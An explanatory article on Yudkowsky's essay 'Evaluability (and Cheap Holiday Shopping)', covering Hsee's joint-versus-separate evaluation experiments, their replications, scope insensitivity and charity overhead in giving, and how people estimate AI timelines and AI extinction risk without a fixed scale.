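# Yudkowsky's "Evaluability (And Cheap Holiday Shopping)" and the judging of AI risk without a point of comparison

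## The 2007 post and the experiments behind it

"Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. It discusses the behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee's finding that people who judge one thing by itself rely on whatever is easy to judge, which may not be what matters most. Yudkowsky (2007) turned this finding into half-serious advice on how to look generous on a small budget. The essay deals with gifts, consumer goods and gambles. Neighboring essays and later research apply the same idea to donations and to predictions about technology.

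Yudkowsky posted the essay on 28 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His posts from those years later became the Sequences, the founding texts of the online community Less Wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, which defends that community against a critic, names Yudkowsky as its founder and calls his writings extremely influential. In the collected edition on Read the Sequences, *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)* comes after "The Affect Heuristic", which is about judging things by the good or bad feelings they arouse, and before "Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism".

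### The two dictionaries

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were music majors looking for a music dictionary in a used book store. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and named a price they would pay for each, a setup called *joint evaluation*. The rest saw only one and believed that the store had no other, which is called *separate evaluation*.

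Students who saw a single dictionary offered an average of $24 for A and $20 for B. Students who saw both offered $19 for A and $27 for B. This is a *preference reversal*, in which people rate one option above another when asked one way and below it when asked another way. Psychologists had known of reversals since around 1970, but mostly between different kinds of question, such as choosing between gambles and setting prices on them. Hsee kept the question the same and changed only whether people saw one dictionary or both.

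Yudkowsky reports the four prices but not how firm they are. The $8 gap in joint evaluation was very unlikely to be chance (p < .001). The $4 gap in separate evaluation was weak (p = .1): a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten even if students valued the two dictionaries equally. The reversal itself was strong (p < .001), but the test for it concerns the difference between the two gaps:

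t = [(J_A − J_B) − (S_A − S_B)] / SE

Here J_A is the mean price of dictionary A in joint evaluation and S_A is its mean price in separate evaluation, with J_B and S_B defined likewise for dictionary B. SE is the standard error, which depends on the spread of prices and the size of each group. With the prices above, the top line comes to (19 − 27) − (24 − 20) = −12, and two thirds of that difference comes from the students who saw both books. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the number of entries counts for more when people can compare it, but much weaker evidence that people will pay more for the worse dictionary when they judge each one alone.

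Hsee's hiring experiment is stronger evidence on that point. He asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the mean offers. When students judged one candidate alone, they offered $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the more experienced one, a large and reliable gap. When they judged both together, they offered the experienced candidate more, $33,200 against $31,200, but in this experiment the joint gap was the weak one (p = .1).

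The hiring experiment also measured *evaluability*, the idea that gives the hypothesis its name. Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. On a scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"), students who saw one candidate averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. They understood what 70 programs were but did not know whether 70 was a lot. Hsee and colleagues give the similar example of a traveler who doesn't know local prices and so cannot say whether a $50 hotel room is cheap. A local would know at once, so evaluability depends on the judge as much as on the attribute.

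A student who sees only dictionary B cannot easily tell whether 20,000 entries is good, but knows that a torn cover is bad, and so bases the price on the cover. When dictionary A appears next to it, the student can compare the entry counts and see that B has twice as many. The comparison adds little to the judgment of the cover, which was already easy. The attribute that is hard to judge alone therefore gains weight in joint evaluation, and any reversal should favor the option that is better on it.

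### The scarf, the coat and the ice cream

The gift advice in the post is based on later experiments. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) had 83 students imagine a goodbye present from a friend. Half read about a $55 wool coat and half about a $45 wool scarf, and each rated the friend's generosity from 0 to 6. The scarf giver averaged 5.63 and the coat giver 5.00. Hsee calls this the *less-is-better effect*, in which the less valuable of two options gets the higher rating when people judge each one alone.

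The students knew more than Yudkowsky's summary suggests. Hsee told the first group that coats in the store ran from $50 to $500, and the second that scarves ran from $5 to $50. He analyzes the result in three parts:

- The *value of concern* is what ought to matter, here the price of the gift: $55 against $45.
- The *reference* is whatever the judge measures that value against, here the prices of other coats or other scarves.
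- The *relation to reference* is where the value falls: near the bottom for the coat, near the top for the scarf.

Without a comparison, it is hard to judge whether $55 is a lot to spend on a friend, but easy to judge a coat that is nearly the cheapest in the store. In general, let X be the value being judged and R its reference point, with H marking the more valuable option and L the less valuable one. The effect can arise when X_H > X_L but X_H < R_H and X_L > R_L. People respond to whether X is above or below R, and give little attention to X itself or to the choice of R.

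One possible objection is that a good scarf is more useful than a poor coat. Hsee replies that the question was about generosity, which should depend on what the giver spent. That is reasonable, but a person might also think it generous to pick the best item of its kind. This experiment had no joint condition, so it cannot show that students would have changed their minds on seeing both gifts.

The ice cream experiment includes that condition and removes the doubt about usefulness. Vendor H puts 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, which looks underfilled. Vendor L puts 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, which overflows. Among 69 students, those who saw only one serving would pay $1.66 for H and $2.26 for L, while those who saw both would pay $1.85 for H and $1.56 for L. The cup's size doesn't change how much ice cream the buyer gets, so it should matter only as a reference point. Hsee found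 the same pattern when he used life-size drawings, stated no ounces and made the larger cup exactly full, so the effect did not depend on an underfilled cup.

In another version, 104 students priced dinnerware at a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, which left 31 intact pieces. Students who saw only one set would pay $32.69 on average for the smaller and $23.25 for the larger. Those who saw both would pay $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger.

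Hsee expected the effect to have limits. Someone in the ice cream trade, who knows what 8 ounces is worth, might not be misled by the size of the cup. Two overfilled cups would probably not produce a reversal either, because both servings would look good relative to the size of their cups. He also avoided calling the separate judgments irrational preferences, because students who saw only one cup never knowingly chose the smaller serving over the larger.

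### Turning the reversal off

If people misjudge the dictionary because they lack a standard for "20,000 entries", giving them a standard should help even when they see only one option. Hsee tested this in 1996 with 202 students and two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had .003 percent distortion; the other held 20 discs and had .01 percent. He told all the students that lower distortion meant better sound, but few would have known whether .01 percent was good.

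Students who saw only one machine would pay $256 for the 20-disc changer and $212 for the better-sounding one. Students who saw both would pay more for the better-sounding one, $228 against $204. Hsee then gave other students an extra sentence saying that distortion on most machines ran from .002 percent at best to .012 percent at worst. These students would pay more for the better-sounding machine whether they saw one machine ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186). The extra sentence removed the reversal with only a modest gain in understanding. Students' own ratings of how well they could judge the distortion figure rose from 1.98 to 2.53 out of 4, still well short of their ratings for disc capacity.

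This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because Hsee changed the evaluability of one attribute and kept the machines the same. It also means a known range can replace a side-by-side comparison.

Hsee told people a range in both the CD changer experiment and the gift experiment. The range corrected their judgment of the CD changers but helped to mislead them about the gifts, because the two CD changers shared a range, while the coat and the scarf each had their own. A reference point makes a number easy to judge, but separate judgments of two options agree with a direct comparison only if both use the same reference point.

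Hsee and colleagues later measured how much different kinds of reference information help. They had 294 students rate a foreign applicant's academic potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score, which was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Students who knew only that higher was better gave almost the same rating whatever the score, from 5.13 for the lowest to 5.84 for the highest. Students who knew that the average was 1,250 gave similar ratings to the two scores below it (4.56 and 4.71) and higher, but again similar, ratings to the two above it (6.40 and 6.84). Only students who knew the worst and best scores clearly distinguished all four, with ratings of 3.04, 3.98, 6.52 and 8.30. People can use an average to judge whether a score is high or low, but they need something like a range to judge how high or low it is.

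### A gamble improved by a loss

Yudkowsky's oddest example comes from Slovic, Finucane and colleagues' *Rational Actors or Rational Fools*. One group rated the attractiveness of a gamble with a 7/36 chance of winning $9 and a 29/36 chance of winning nothing. Their mean rating was 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20. Another group rated a gamble with the same chance of winning $9, but a 29/36 chance of losing 5 cents. The second gamble is strictly worse, by about 4 cents on average, yet its mean rating was 14.9.

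Slovic (2000), in the similarly titled *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*, explains the result through evaluability. Probability has a scale from 0 to 1 with an obvious midpoint, so anyone can see that 7/36 is a poor chance. People have no such scale for judging $9, so the poor odds dominate their view of the first gamble. In the second, the 5-cent loss gives people something to compare the $9 with, which makes the prize look very good.

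Bateman, Dent and colleagues (2007) report the fuller set of experiments in *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles*. In a pilot study, raising the chance of winning from 7/36 to 28/36 increased the mean rating from 6.4 to 14.0, while raising the prize from $3 to $12 increased it only from 9.4 to 10.8. The effect of the small loss appeared in choices as well as ratings. When the alternative was a sure $2, 33 percent of students chose the plain gamble and 61 percent chose the one with the loss. Yudkowsky cites these shares but not those from the companion test with a sure $4, which were about 30 and 36 percent, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

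Two of the results count against the idea that a small loss just makes a gamble more exciting. A 5-cent gain in place of nothing also raised the ratings, from 8.66 to 11.40 in a sample from New York State. And when 44 British students saw both gambles together, with pounds and pence for dollars and cents, they rated the one without the loss higher, by 13.09 to 9.82. This second result supports Yudkowsky's remark that the trick works only when people do not see the gambles side by side.

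In *The loss‐bet paradox*, Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2018) found that the effect was stronger in people with better number skills. It also appeared among 58 accountants with an average of more than 30 years' experience, who rated the gamble with the loss 10.5 and the plain one 7.4 (p = .054). When Peters and colleagues told members of the public to consider how much bigger $9 was than 5 cents, ratings rose among the less numerate as well. So the mistake comes from making an irrelevant comparison. People needed to compare the gamble with the other one, but they could only compare the amounts within the gamble they were looking at.

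### The gift advice, and what the post leaves out

Yudkowsky's advice relies on the shopper comparing possible gifts side by side (joint evaluation) while the recipient sees only one (separate evaluation). In the text at Read the Sequences, he imagines spending $400 on either an iPod Touch or a Nintendo Wii. Someone given the iPod sees the most expensive music player, while someone given the Wii sees the least expensive game machine. He therefore advises the giver to set a budget and look for "the most worthless object which costs that amount." He suggests a $25 candle over a $25 shirt, and regrets that there is no custom of giving $25 toothpicks. The advice applies only when the goal is to display friendship, not to help the recipient.

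Hsee had already recommended giving a top item from a cheap category over a bottom item from an expensive one. He also advised a speaker who expects 50 listeners to book a room with 50 seats. Yudkowsky mainly added the joke of taking the gift advice to its limit, and no experiment supports it that far. The advice also works only if the recipient knows roughly what the gift cost and what such things usually cost. Hsee's students knew both because he told them, but someone with no idea what candles cost would have no reference point for judging an expensive one.

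The post's most important omission is the CD-changer experiment. Someone who read only the post would conclude that the only solution is to see the options side by side, but Hsee had already shown that one sentence about the range can be enough. Yudkowsky does not discuss whether joint evaluation is the better guide, a question Hsee thought had no single answer. He also does not mention charity or scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a benefit almost the same regardless of how many it reaches. He mentions artificial intelligence once, in a quip that nobody who appreciates the human mind would want to build a machine like it, and does not discuss the risks of AI.

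### The 2023 replication

Hsee's samples were small and made up entirely of students. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the gift, ice cream and dinnerware experiments with 403 participants after registering their plans. They measured effects in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For the joint conditions, where the same person prices both options, they used a related measure, d_z, which is not strictly comparable with the original figures.

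| Experiment | Original effect | Replication effect (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts, judged alone: less is better | 0.70 | 0.99 (0.72 to 1.26) |
| Ice cream, judged alone: less is better | 0.74 | 0.32 (0.07 to 0.56) |
| Dinnerware, judged alone: less is better | 0.97 | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.02) |
| Ice cream, side by side: more is better | 0.92 | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) |
| Dinnerware, side by side: more is better | 0.37 | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) |

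Hsee's surprising finding, that people judging options separately value the lesser one more, held up in all three experiments, although the ice cream effect shrank by more than half. There was less support for the finding that seemed too obvious to need testing, that people comparing the options side by side value the better one more. Participants who saw both dinnerware sets would pay barely more for the one with seven extra good pieces, and the interval for the difference includes zero. In the abstract of a 2025 SIPS conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, one of the replicators wrote that the supposed mechanism "may not be supported."

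The worry is fair, because on Hsee's account people undervalue the larger set only because they can't tell that 31 good pieces is a lot, and seeing the smaller set should correct this. If it doesn't, perhaps people simply dislike buying broken crockery, and the low price they offer in separate evaluation has little to do with evaluability. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, propose a different account that also fits the separate prices. They argue that people average the parts of a bundle when they judge it alone, so broken saucers lower its value, but add the parts up when they compare it with another bundle.

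But averaging cannot explain all of the results. As Peters and colleagues point out, it implies that adding a 5-cent loss should make a gamble less attractive. It also gives no reason why a sentence about the range of distortion figures should change what people pay for a CD changer. The dinnerware result counts against evaluability as an explanation of the dinnerware experiment, and less strongly against the hypothesis in general. Vonasch and colleagues did not repeat the CD-changer experiment, which tests the mechanism most directly.

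## Lives saved and charities judged one at a time

Most donors see one appeal at a time. The most important figure in an appeal is usually the number of people or animals the money will help, but donors with nothing to compare it to may find it as hard to judge as the number of entries in a dictionary. Hsee's hypothesis therefore predicts that donors will give it too little weight. Several experiments suggest that they do, although evaluability explains only some of the results.

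### 2,000 birds or 200,000

Yudkowsky had written about this problem earlier in 2007, in a post called *Scope Insensitivity*. His main example is a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Three groups each said what they would pay to save a different number of birds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

The survey comes from *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992). Contingent valuation prices things that nobody sells by asking people what they would pay for them. The researchers surveyed shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area, and about 400 people answered each version of the questionnaire. It described a rule requiring owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, and asked for the most that the household would agree to pay each year in higher prices.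 After the researchers removed non-answers, protest answers and extreme bids, about 285 amounts remained for each version. The median was $25 in all three, so a few large bids cannot account for the similar averages.

Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, describe this kind of response with a formula:

R = X × N^b

Here N is the number of lives at risk, R is the size of the response, X is the response to a single life, and b is the sensitivity to numbers. Every life counts equally if b is 1, while each additional life adds less than the one before if b is between 0 and 1. The averages for 2,000 and 200,000 birds imply a b of about 0.02, because a hundredfold increase in birds raised the offers by only 10 percent. People were more sensitive in a survey about chlorinated drinking water that Yudkowsky also cites, where a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised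 offers from $3.78 to $15.23, which implies a b of about 0.2.

### Percentages and counts

According to the evaluability account, people who can't tell whether 200,000 birds is a lot rely on something easier to evaluate, such as a percentage or how they feel about a dying bird.

The bird questionnaire included percentages, which Yudkowsky does not mention. It put the region's waterfowl population at 8.5 million and, depending on the version, described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the population. Anyone who went by these percentages would have thought all three death counts were small, so the survey is a poor test of how people respond to a count given without a percentage.

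Slovic (2007) describes a better example, in which about 200 people rated, from 0 to 20, their support for buying airport safety equipment. Each person read only one description of the benefit.

| Benefit as described | Lives saved | Mean support |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 150 lives | 150 | 10.4 |
| Saves 98% of 150 lives | 147 | 13.6 |
| Saves 95% of 150 lives | about 143 | 12.9 |
| Saves 90% of 150 lives | 135 | 11.7 |
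| Saves 85% of 150 lives | about 128 | 10.9 |

Only the 98 and 95 percent versions got clearly more support than the plain 150 lives. But even at 85 percent, people supported saving about 128 lives as much as others supported saving 150. Slovic's explanation is that saving 150 lives is good in a vague way, while 98 percent is close to the top of a scale that everyone knows. This is another case of the less-is-better effect, because people judge the lives saved against the number at risk, as they judged the ice cream against the size of its cup. Readers also learn from the percentage that the equipment will protect nearly everyone in danger. That might be a reason to think the equipment works well, but it is no reason to prefer saving 147 lives to saving 150.

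Other studies fit this explanation. Yudkowsky cites one in which people gave more support to saving 4,500 Rwandan refugees when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. According to Slovic, the same researchers found that the number of lives saved mattered more than the proportion when people compared programs directly.

Proportions may also help explain why people give so much to a single named victim. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the most important reason is that a large share of the people at risk can be saved. When an appeal is about one child, saving that child saves everyone the appeal describes. In an experiment by Kogut and Ritov, people who saw only one appeal gave more to a single identified victim than to a group, but people who saw both shifted toward the group.

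### What evaluability leaves unexplained

Yudkowsky's post does not mention evaluability and offers other explanations. One is *valuation by prototype*, in which people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, and the feeling this arouses determines what they offer. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. The two explanations are compatible. Evaluability explains why people neglect the number, and the prototype explains what they use instead.

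Another explanation is the *purchase of moral satisfaction*, in which people spend enough to feel that they have done their duty. The amount depends on their personality and income, not on the number of birds. This explanation competes more directly with evaluability, because if it is right, comparing two causes might lead people to send their money to the better one without making them any more willing to give.

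A third possibility is *psychophysical numbing*. People notice a change in brightness or loudness less when the light or sound is already strong, and they may respond to additional deaths in the same way. Numbing would give a b between 0 and 1, but it cannot explain a response that shrinks as the number of victims grows. Dickert and colleagues cite a study in which compassion for children in need fell as soon as there was more than one child. Evaluability doesn't explain this either, because anyone can see that two children are more than one. Dickert and colleagues suggest that groups arouse weaker emotions than individuals do, and that thinking about victims one cannot help makes helping the others less satisfying.

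Some insensitivity to the number of lives saved may be reasonable. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that someone who would pay $100 to save 10 swans cannot pay $1 million to save 100,000, and might sensibly offer a fair share of the cost. This is a good reason not to expect b to be 1, but it explains less well why the median offer for birds stayed at $25, since many households could have paid more.

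Desvousges and colleagues found another reason while testing their questionnaires. Many people were estimating what a program would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Covering a pond with netting costs the same however many birds land on it, so anyone who reasoned this way should have given the same answer to all three versions. The researchers added wording to discourage this, but some shoppers may have done it anyway.

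Some people also favor the higher percentage when they can compare both counts, which is harder to explain by evaluability. Dickert and colleagues asked participants at the University of Vienna to choose between feeding 102 of 115 people at risk of starvation and feeding 105 of 247. About two thirds of the 36 who answered chose to feed 102. Yet most of the same participants had said that aid should rise in step with the number of people in need. Bartels (2006), in *Proportion dominance*, used a similar choice, between saving 225 people (75 percent of those at risk) and 230 (25 percent). Both the number and the percentage influenced preferences, and on reflection most participants accepted that saving fewer people for the sake of a higher percentage was wrong. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, attributes the preference to faulty reasoning and not to a general taste for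 high percentages.

The results show that people do not always go by the larger number, even when they see both numbers side by side. But the options in both of these choices differed by only three or five lives, and people may have treated the percentage as a tiebreaker. The results do not show that anyone would choose to save 2,000 lives over 200,000.

### Overhead and lives saved

Donors also have to decide which charity to support, and they can often go by either a figure that is easy to judge or one that is hard. The first is the *overhead ratio*, the share of a charity's spending that goes to administration. The second is *cost-effectiveness*, the good done per unit of money, such as lives saved per $1,000. A donor who knows how many lives a charity saves per $1,000 has little use for the overhead ratio, because the $1,000 already includes administration. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues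 (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, cite research that found no correlation between the two figures. They ran four online experiments with American participants to see which figure donors use.

In Study 1, 94 people read about one or both of two imaginary charities. For every $1,000 donated, Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved 5 lives, while Charity B spent $50 on administration and saved 2. Charity A needed $200 in donations to save a life, and Charity B needed $500. People who saw only one charity would give an average of $156 to A and $254 to B (p = .021). People who saw both would give $310 to A and $102 to B (p < .001). The preference reversed strongly, and unlike in the dictionary experiment, the difference between people who saw only one option was also statistically significant.

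The two conditions also differed in that people who saw both charities had a $500 limit for the pair, so a large gift to one left less for the other. This probably widened the gap in joint evaluation, but it doesn't explain why the charity with high overhead received more.

In Study 2, Caviola and colleagues asked whether donors care about overhead only as a clue to cost-effectiveness. They divided 201 people into seven groups. Four groups each saw one charity, and the other three each saw a charity that saved 5 lives alongside one that saved 2 lives and had 5 percent overhead.

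| Overhead | Lives saved per $1,000 | Mean gift when judged alone | Mean gift when paired with the 2-life charity | Gift to the 2-life charity in that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| 30% | 5 | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| 90% | 5 | $117 | $241 | $161 |
| 5% | 2 | $316 | – | – |

The clearest support for evaluability comes from the two charities with 5 percent overhead. When people judged them separately, the one that saved 2 lives received slightly more than the one that saved 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .496). When people judged them together, they gave six times as much to the one that saved 5 as to the other.

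The average gift to the charity that saved 5 lives fell from $358 to $241 as its overhead rose from 5 to 90 percent. At 90 percent, people no longer clearly preferred it to the charity that saved 2 lives (p = .064). If donors used overhead only as a clue to cost-effectiveness, they should have ignored it once they could compare the number of lives. Caviola and colleagues infer that people value low overhead for its own sake, but acknowledge that high overhead may also make donors suspect waste or corruption. Participants may also have doubted the figures, since a charity with 90 percent overhead would have to save five lives with the remaining $100.

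In Study 3, the researchers replaced lives saved with tons of carbon dioxide removed. Among 84 people, those who saw only one charity would give $129 if it had 60 percent overhead and removed 500 tons per $1,000, and $230 if it had 5 percent overhead and removed 200 tons. Those who saw both would give $240 to the first and $181 to the second, but the preference was not clear (p = .287). The ratio of 500 to 200 is the same as 5 to 2, and just as easy to see. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people saw no strong difference between 200 and 500 tons. People can see which number is larger when they compare charities, but they still need some idea of how much the difference matters.

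Study 4 examined why overhead is easier to judge. The researchers suspected that a figure is easier to judge as a ratio, which has a natural minimum and maximum. They tested this by changing only how they described the lives saved, not the overhead. All 143 participants read about a charity with 5 percent overhead that saved 2 lives. Those told only that it saved 2 lives would give $287, while those told that it saved 2 of every 10 people at risk would give $224 (p = .031). The ratio made people respond more strongly to the number of lives. But this is only indirect evidence about overhead, and the ratio also reminded people of the eight who would die.

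A ratio of this kind can mislead donors as well as help them. The number of people at risk doesn't affect how many lives $1,000 will save, so a charity could look better just by describing a smaller group. Caviola and colleagues tested only an unflattering ratio, so their study doesn't show whether a flattering one would raise donations.

All of these gifts were hypothetical, and most groups in the first three studies had only about 30 people. Participants also read exact figures for lives saved, which real donors rarely have. Caviola and colleagues add that their results do not prove people act against their own values, because a donor who cannot judge cost-effectiveness might reasonably rely on overhead.

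### The British replication

*Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (Spiteri, 2022) repeated Study 1 with 250 people in Britain. Half read about charities that saved human lives and half about charities that saved animals. One charity saved 5 lives per £100 and had 60 percent overhead, while the other saved 2 lives per £100 and had 5 percent overhead. The choices were again hypothetical, although Spiteri promised to give real charities 5 percent of the stated amounts.

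People who saw only one charity would give an average of £64.60 if it saved 5 human lives and £78.60 if it saved 2. People who saw both would give £65.10 to the charity that saved 5 and £34.90 to the one that saved 2. For animals, the corresponding averages were £48.00 and £61.60 when people saw one charity, and £58.70 and £41.30 when they saw both. Both reversals were statistically reliable (p = .001 for humans and .003 for animals).

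The separate gaps are much less secure. Spiteri reports p = .045 for humans and .078 for animals, but these values fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about .09 and .17. In joint evaluation, the preference for the more effective charity was clear for humans but not for animals, where a two-sided test would give about .12. Spiteri suggests the results for animals were weaker because the question did not say which animals, so people may have imagined anything from dogs to insects.

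The joint averages add up to £100 in both cases, which suggests that people were dividing a fixed sum. If so, each pound moved from one charity to the other changes the gap by two pounds. The £30 gap for human charities then amounts to moving £15 away from an even split, a fairly mild preference for a charity that saves two and a half times as many lives. Some people may have thought it fair to give something to both. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, lists Spiteri's study as a success, which is right for the reversals but somewhat overstates the result for the separate judgments.

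### Asking about one person first

*Unit asking* is meant to give donors a comparison without showing them a second charity. In *Unit Asking* (2013), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues first asked donors what they would hypothetically give to help one needy person, and then what they would give to help the whole group. This raised donations in both real and imagined fund-raisers. The idea is that people who have named an amount for one person will feel they should give more for a group of 20.

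Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, twice repeated the version in which a kindergarten principal wants to buy Christmas gifts for 20 poor children. The original effect was d = 0.88. Simmons found effects of 0.24 with about 100 people in each group and 0.48 with about 150. In the original study, separate groups offered nearly the same amount for one child as for 20. Simmons's participants offered more for 20 even without unit asking, so unit asking had less insensitivity to correct.

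Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in *Unit Asking*, tried the method on 1,039 people, with appeals for children, koalas and forests. Those who first named an amount for one child, koala or forest location would give an average of $15.03 for all 20, compared with $8.25 for those who did not. But in the appeal for children, 34 percent ignored the comparison and named the same amount for 20 as for one, as did 53 percent in the appeal for forests.

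Donors can give more on average without becoming sensitive to numbers. In four studies with 2,045 people, Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, found no evidence that people gave more when the group was larger. The first question raised donations, but the increase did not depend on the size of the group. This resembles Hsee and colleagues' result with exam scores, where people who were given an average could tell whether a score was high or low but not by how much. Donors who have thought about one child know that 20 is more, but they cannot work out from that alone how much more to give. A fifth study, with 537 people, used contingent valuation and did find sensitivity to numbers, however the question was asked. Desvousges and colleagues had used the same general method to ask about birds, so the method does not always produce answers that vary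 as little with the number as theirs did.

The method can also backfire. In *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (2023), Moche and colleagues had participants act as policymakers at an aid organization. In the first study, participants who had already rated a project for one person or a few people then rated their motivation to fund a second project, for four people, at 67 on a 100-point scale, compared with 72 in the control groups. Unit asking worked only when the single person belonged to the same project as the group. Participants in the first study were told to judge each project independently, so they had no reason to compare the two projects, even though they saw them in a row.

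## Estimates of AI timelines and AI risk without a fixed scale

The day after the essay on evaluability, Yudkowsky posted "Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism", about people who have to produce a number rather than judge one. Donors can read that a charity saves five lives, but someone predicting when AI will match human abilities has to come up with the number themselves, and can choose anything from zero upward.

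### Juries without a modulus

Psychologists who study loudness face this problem when they let listeners rate a sound with any number above zero, rather than on a scale from "very quiet" to "very loud". So they usually play a standard sound first, called the *modulus*, and give it a fixed score, such as 10. A listener who finds the next sound twice as loud then answers 20.

Listeners who get no modulus make up their own. One may score two sounds 10 and 15, while another scores them 100 and 150. In symbols:

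R = m × s

Here R is the number a person gives, s is how strong the sound seems, and m is that person's private scaling factor. People who hear sounds the same way but differ in m will agree about which sound is louder and by what ratio, but their raw numbers will be very different.

As evidence that this happens outside the laboratory, Yudkowsky cites a 1998 study of punitive damages, the sums that juries award to punish a defendant. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 867 people eligible for jury service read descriptions of legal cases, including one about a child whose clothes caught fire. Participants rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was, rated how much punishment it deserved, or named an award in dollars. Only the dollar scale had no upper limit.

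The case accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the punishment ratings but only 6 percent of the variation in the dollar awards. When the researchers replaced the dollar amounts with their ranks, from lowest to highest, the figure rose from 6 to 51 percent. People largely agreed about which defendants should pay more but hardly agreed about how much. Taking the median of 12 randomly chosen answers, roughly as a jury might, did little to make the dollar awards more consistent.

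Private scales are a good explanation of this, though probably not a complete one. Ranking also removes the influence of a few enormous awards, which can dominate the raw figures. A commenter on the post pointed out that people may disagree about how large a penalty it takes to deter a company, which would make the dollar amounts vary more even if everyone used the same scale. The commenter still found Yudkowsky's explanation more plausible.

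### What "five hundred years" might mean

Yudkowsky thought that many predictions about the future work like jury awards of damages. He recalled a mainstream AI researcher who told him that human-level AI was five hundred years away. Yudkowsky guessed that the researcher was expressing how hard the problem felt. On a scale with a maximum, the researcher would have marked "extremely hard", as people do for most problems they don't know how to solve. Without a maximum, people pick a number that sounds extreme, perhaps 50 or 500, and add "years". Others may be expressing how much they like the idea of AI, giving smaller numbers the more they like it.

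Yudkowsky offered no experiment on AI forecasts, but his idea is testable. If the dates people give express feelings, people who disagree wildly about the number of years should still agree about which technologies will take longer. One commenter asked whether he had tried this by having the same people date other futuristic inventions. Another pointed out that if a forecast is the product of several quantities, one very uncertain quantity is enough to scatter the answers, even if every forecaster reasons carefully. A wide spread of dates is therefore weak evidence that the dates express feelings. It would be better evidence if people agreed on the order of the technologies but disagreed on the number of years.

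Forecasts built on measured trends leave less room for a private scale. Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every d months. The time until it reaches a target is:

T = d × log₂(target level / present level)

If the doubling time d is six months and the target is 1,000 times the present level, the time T to reach it is about five years. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI requires ten times more than that adds only 20 months. Vagueness about "human-level" therefore shifts the date by a couple of years, whereas Yudkowsky's researcher could shift it by centuries. A feeling of difficulty can still influence the choice of measure or prompt a hunch that the trend will stall, but other people can see these assumptions and argue with them.

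The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some evidence on this. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The experts' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $65 million and the superforecasters' was $35 million, less than a factor of two apart. The two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were 3 percent and 0.38 percent respectively, about a factor of eight apart.

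Individual answers varied far more. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Results since then have not shown whose estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

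### Do risk estimates behave like private scales?

Unlike a dollar award, a probability has an upper limit, which is 1. But it has no smallest value above zero, so small probabilities have no fixed scale. The chance of an unlikely event can be anywhere from 1 in a hundred to 1 in a trillion, and most people have no more feeling for differences within that range than a juror has for the difference between $1 million and $10 million.

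According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Private scales would produce this pattern, because a person with a large m would give higher estimates on any topic. However, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suggests other reasons in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Some people may think the world is fragile in general, or expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

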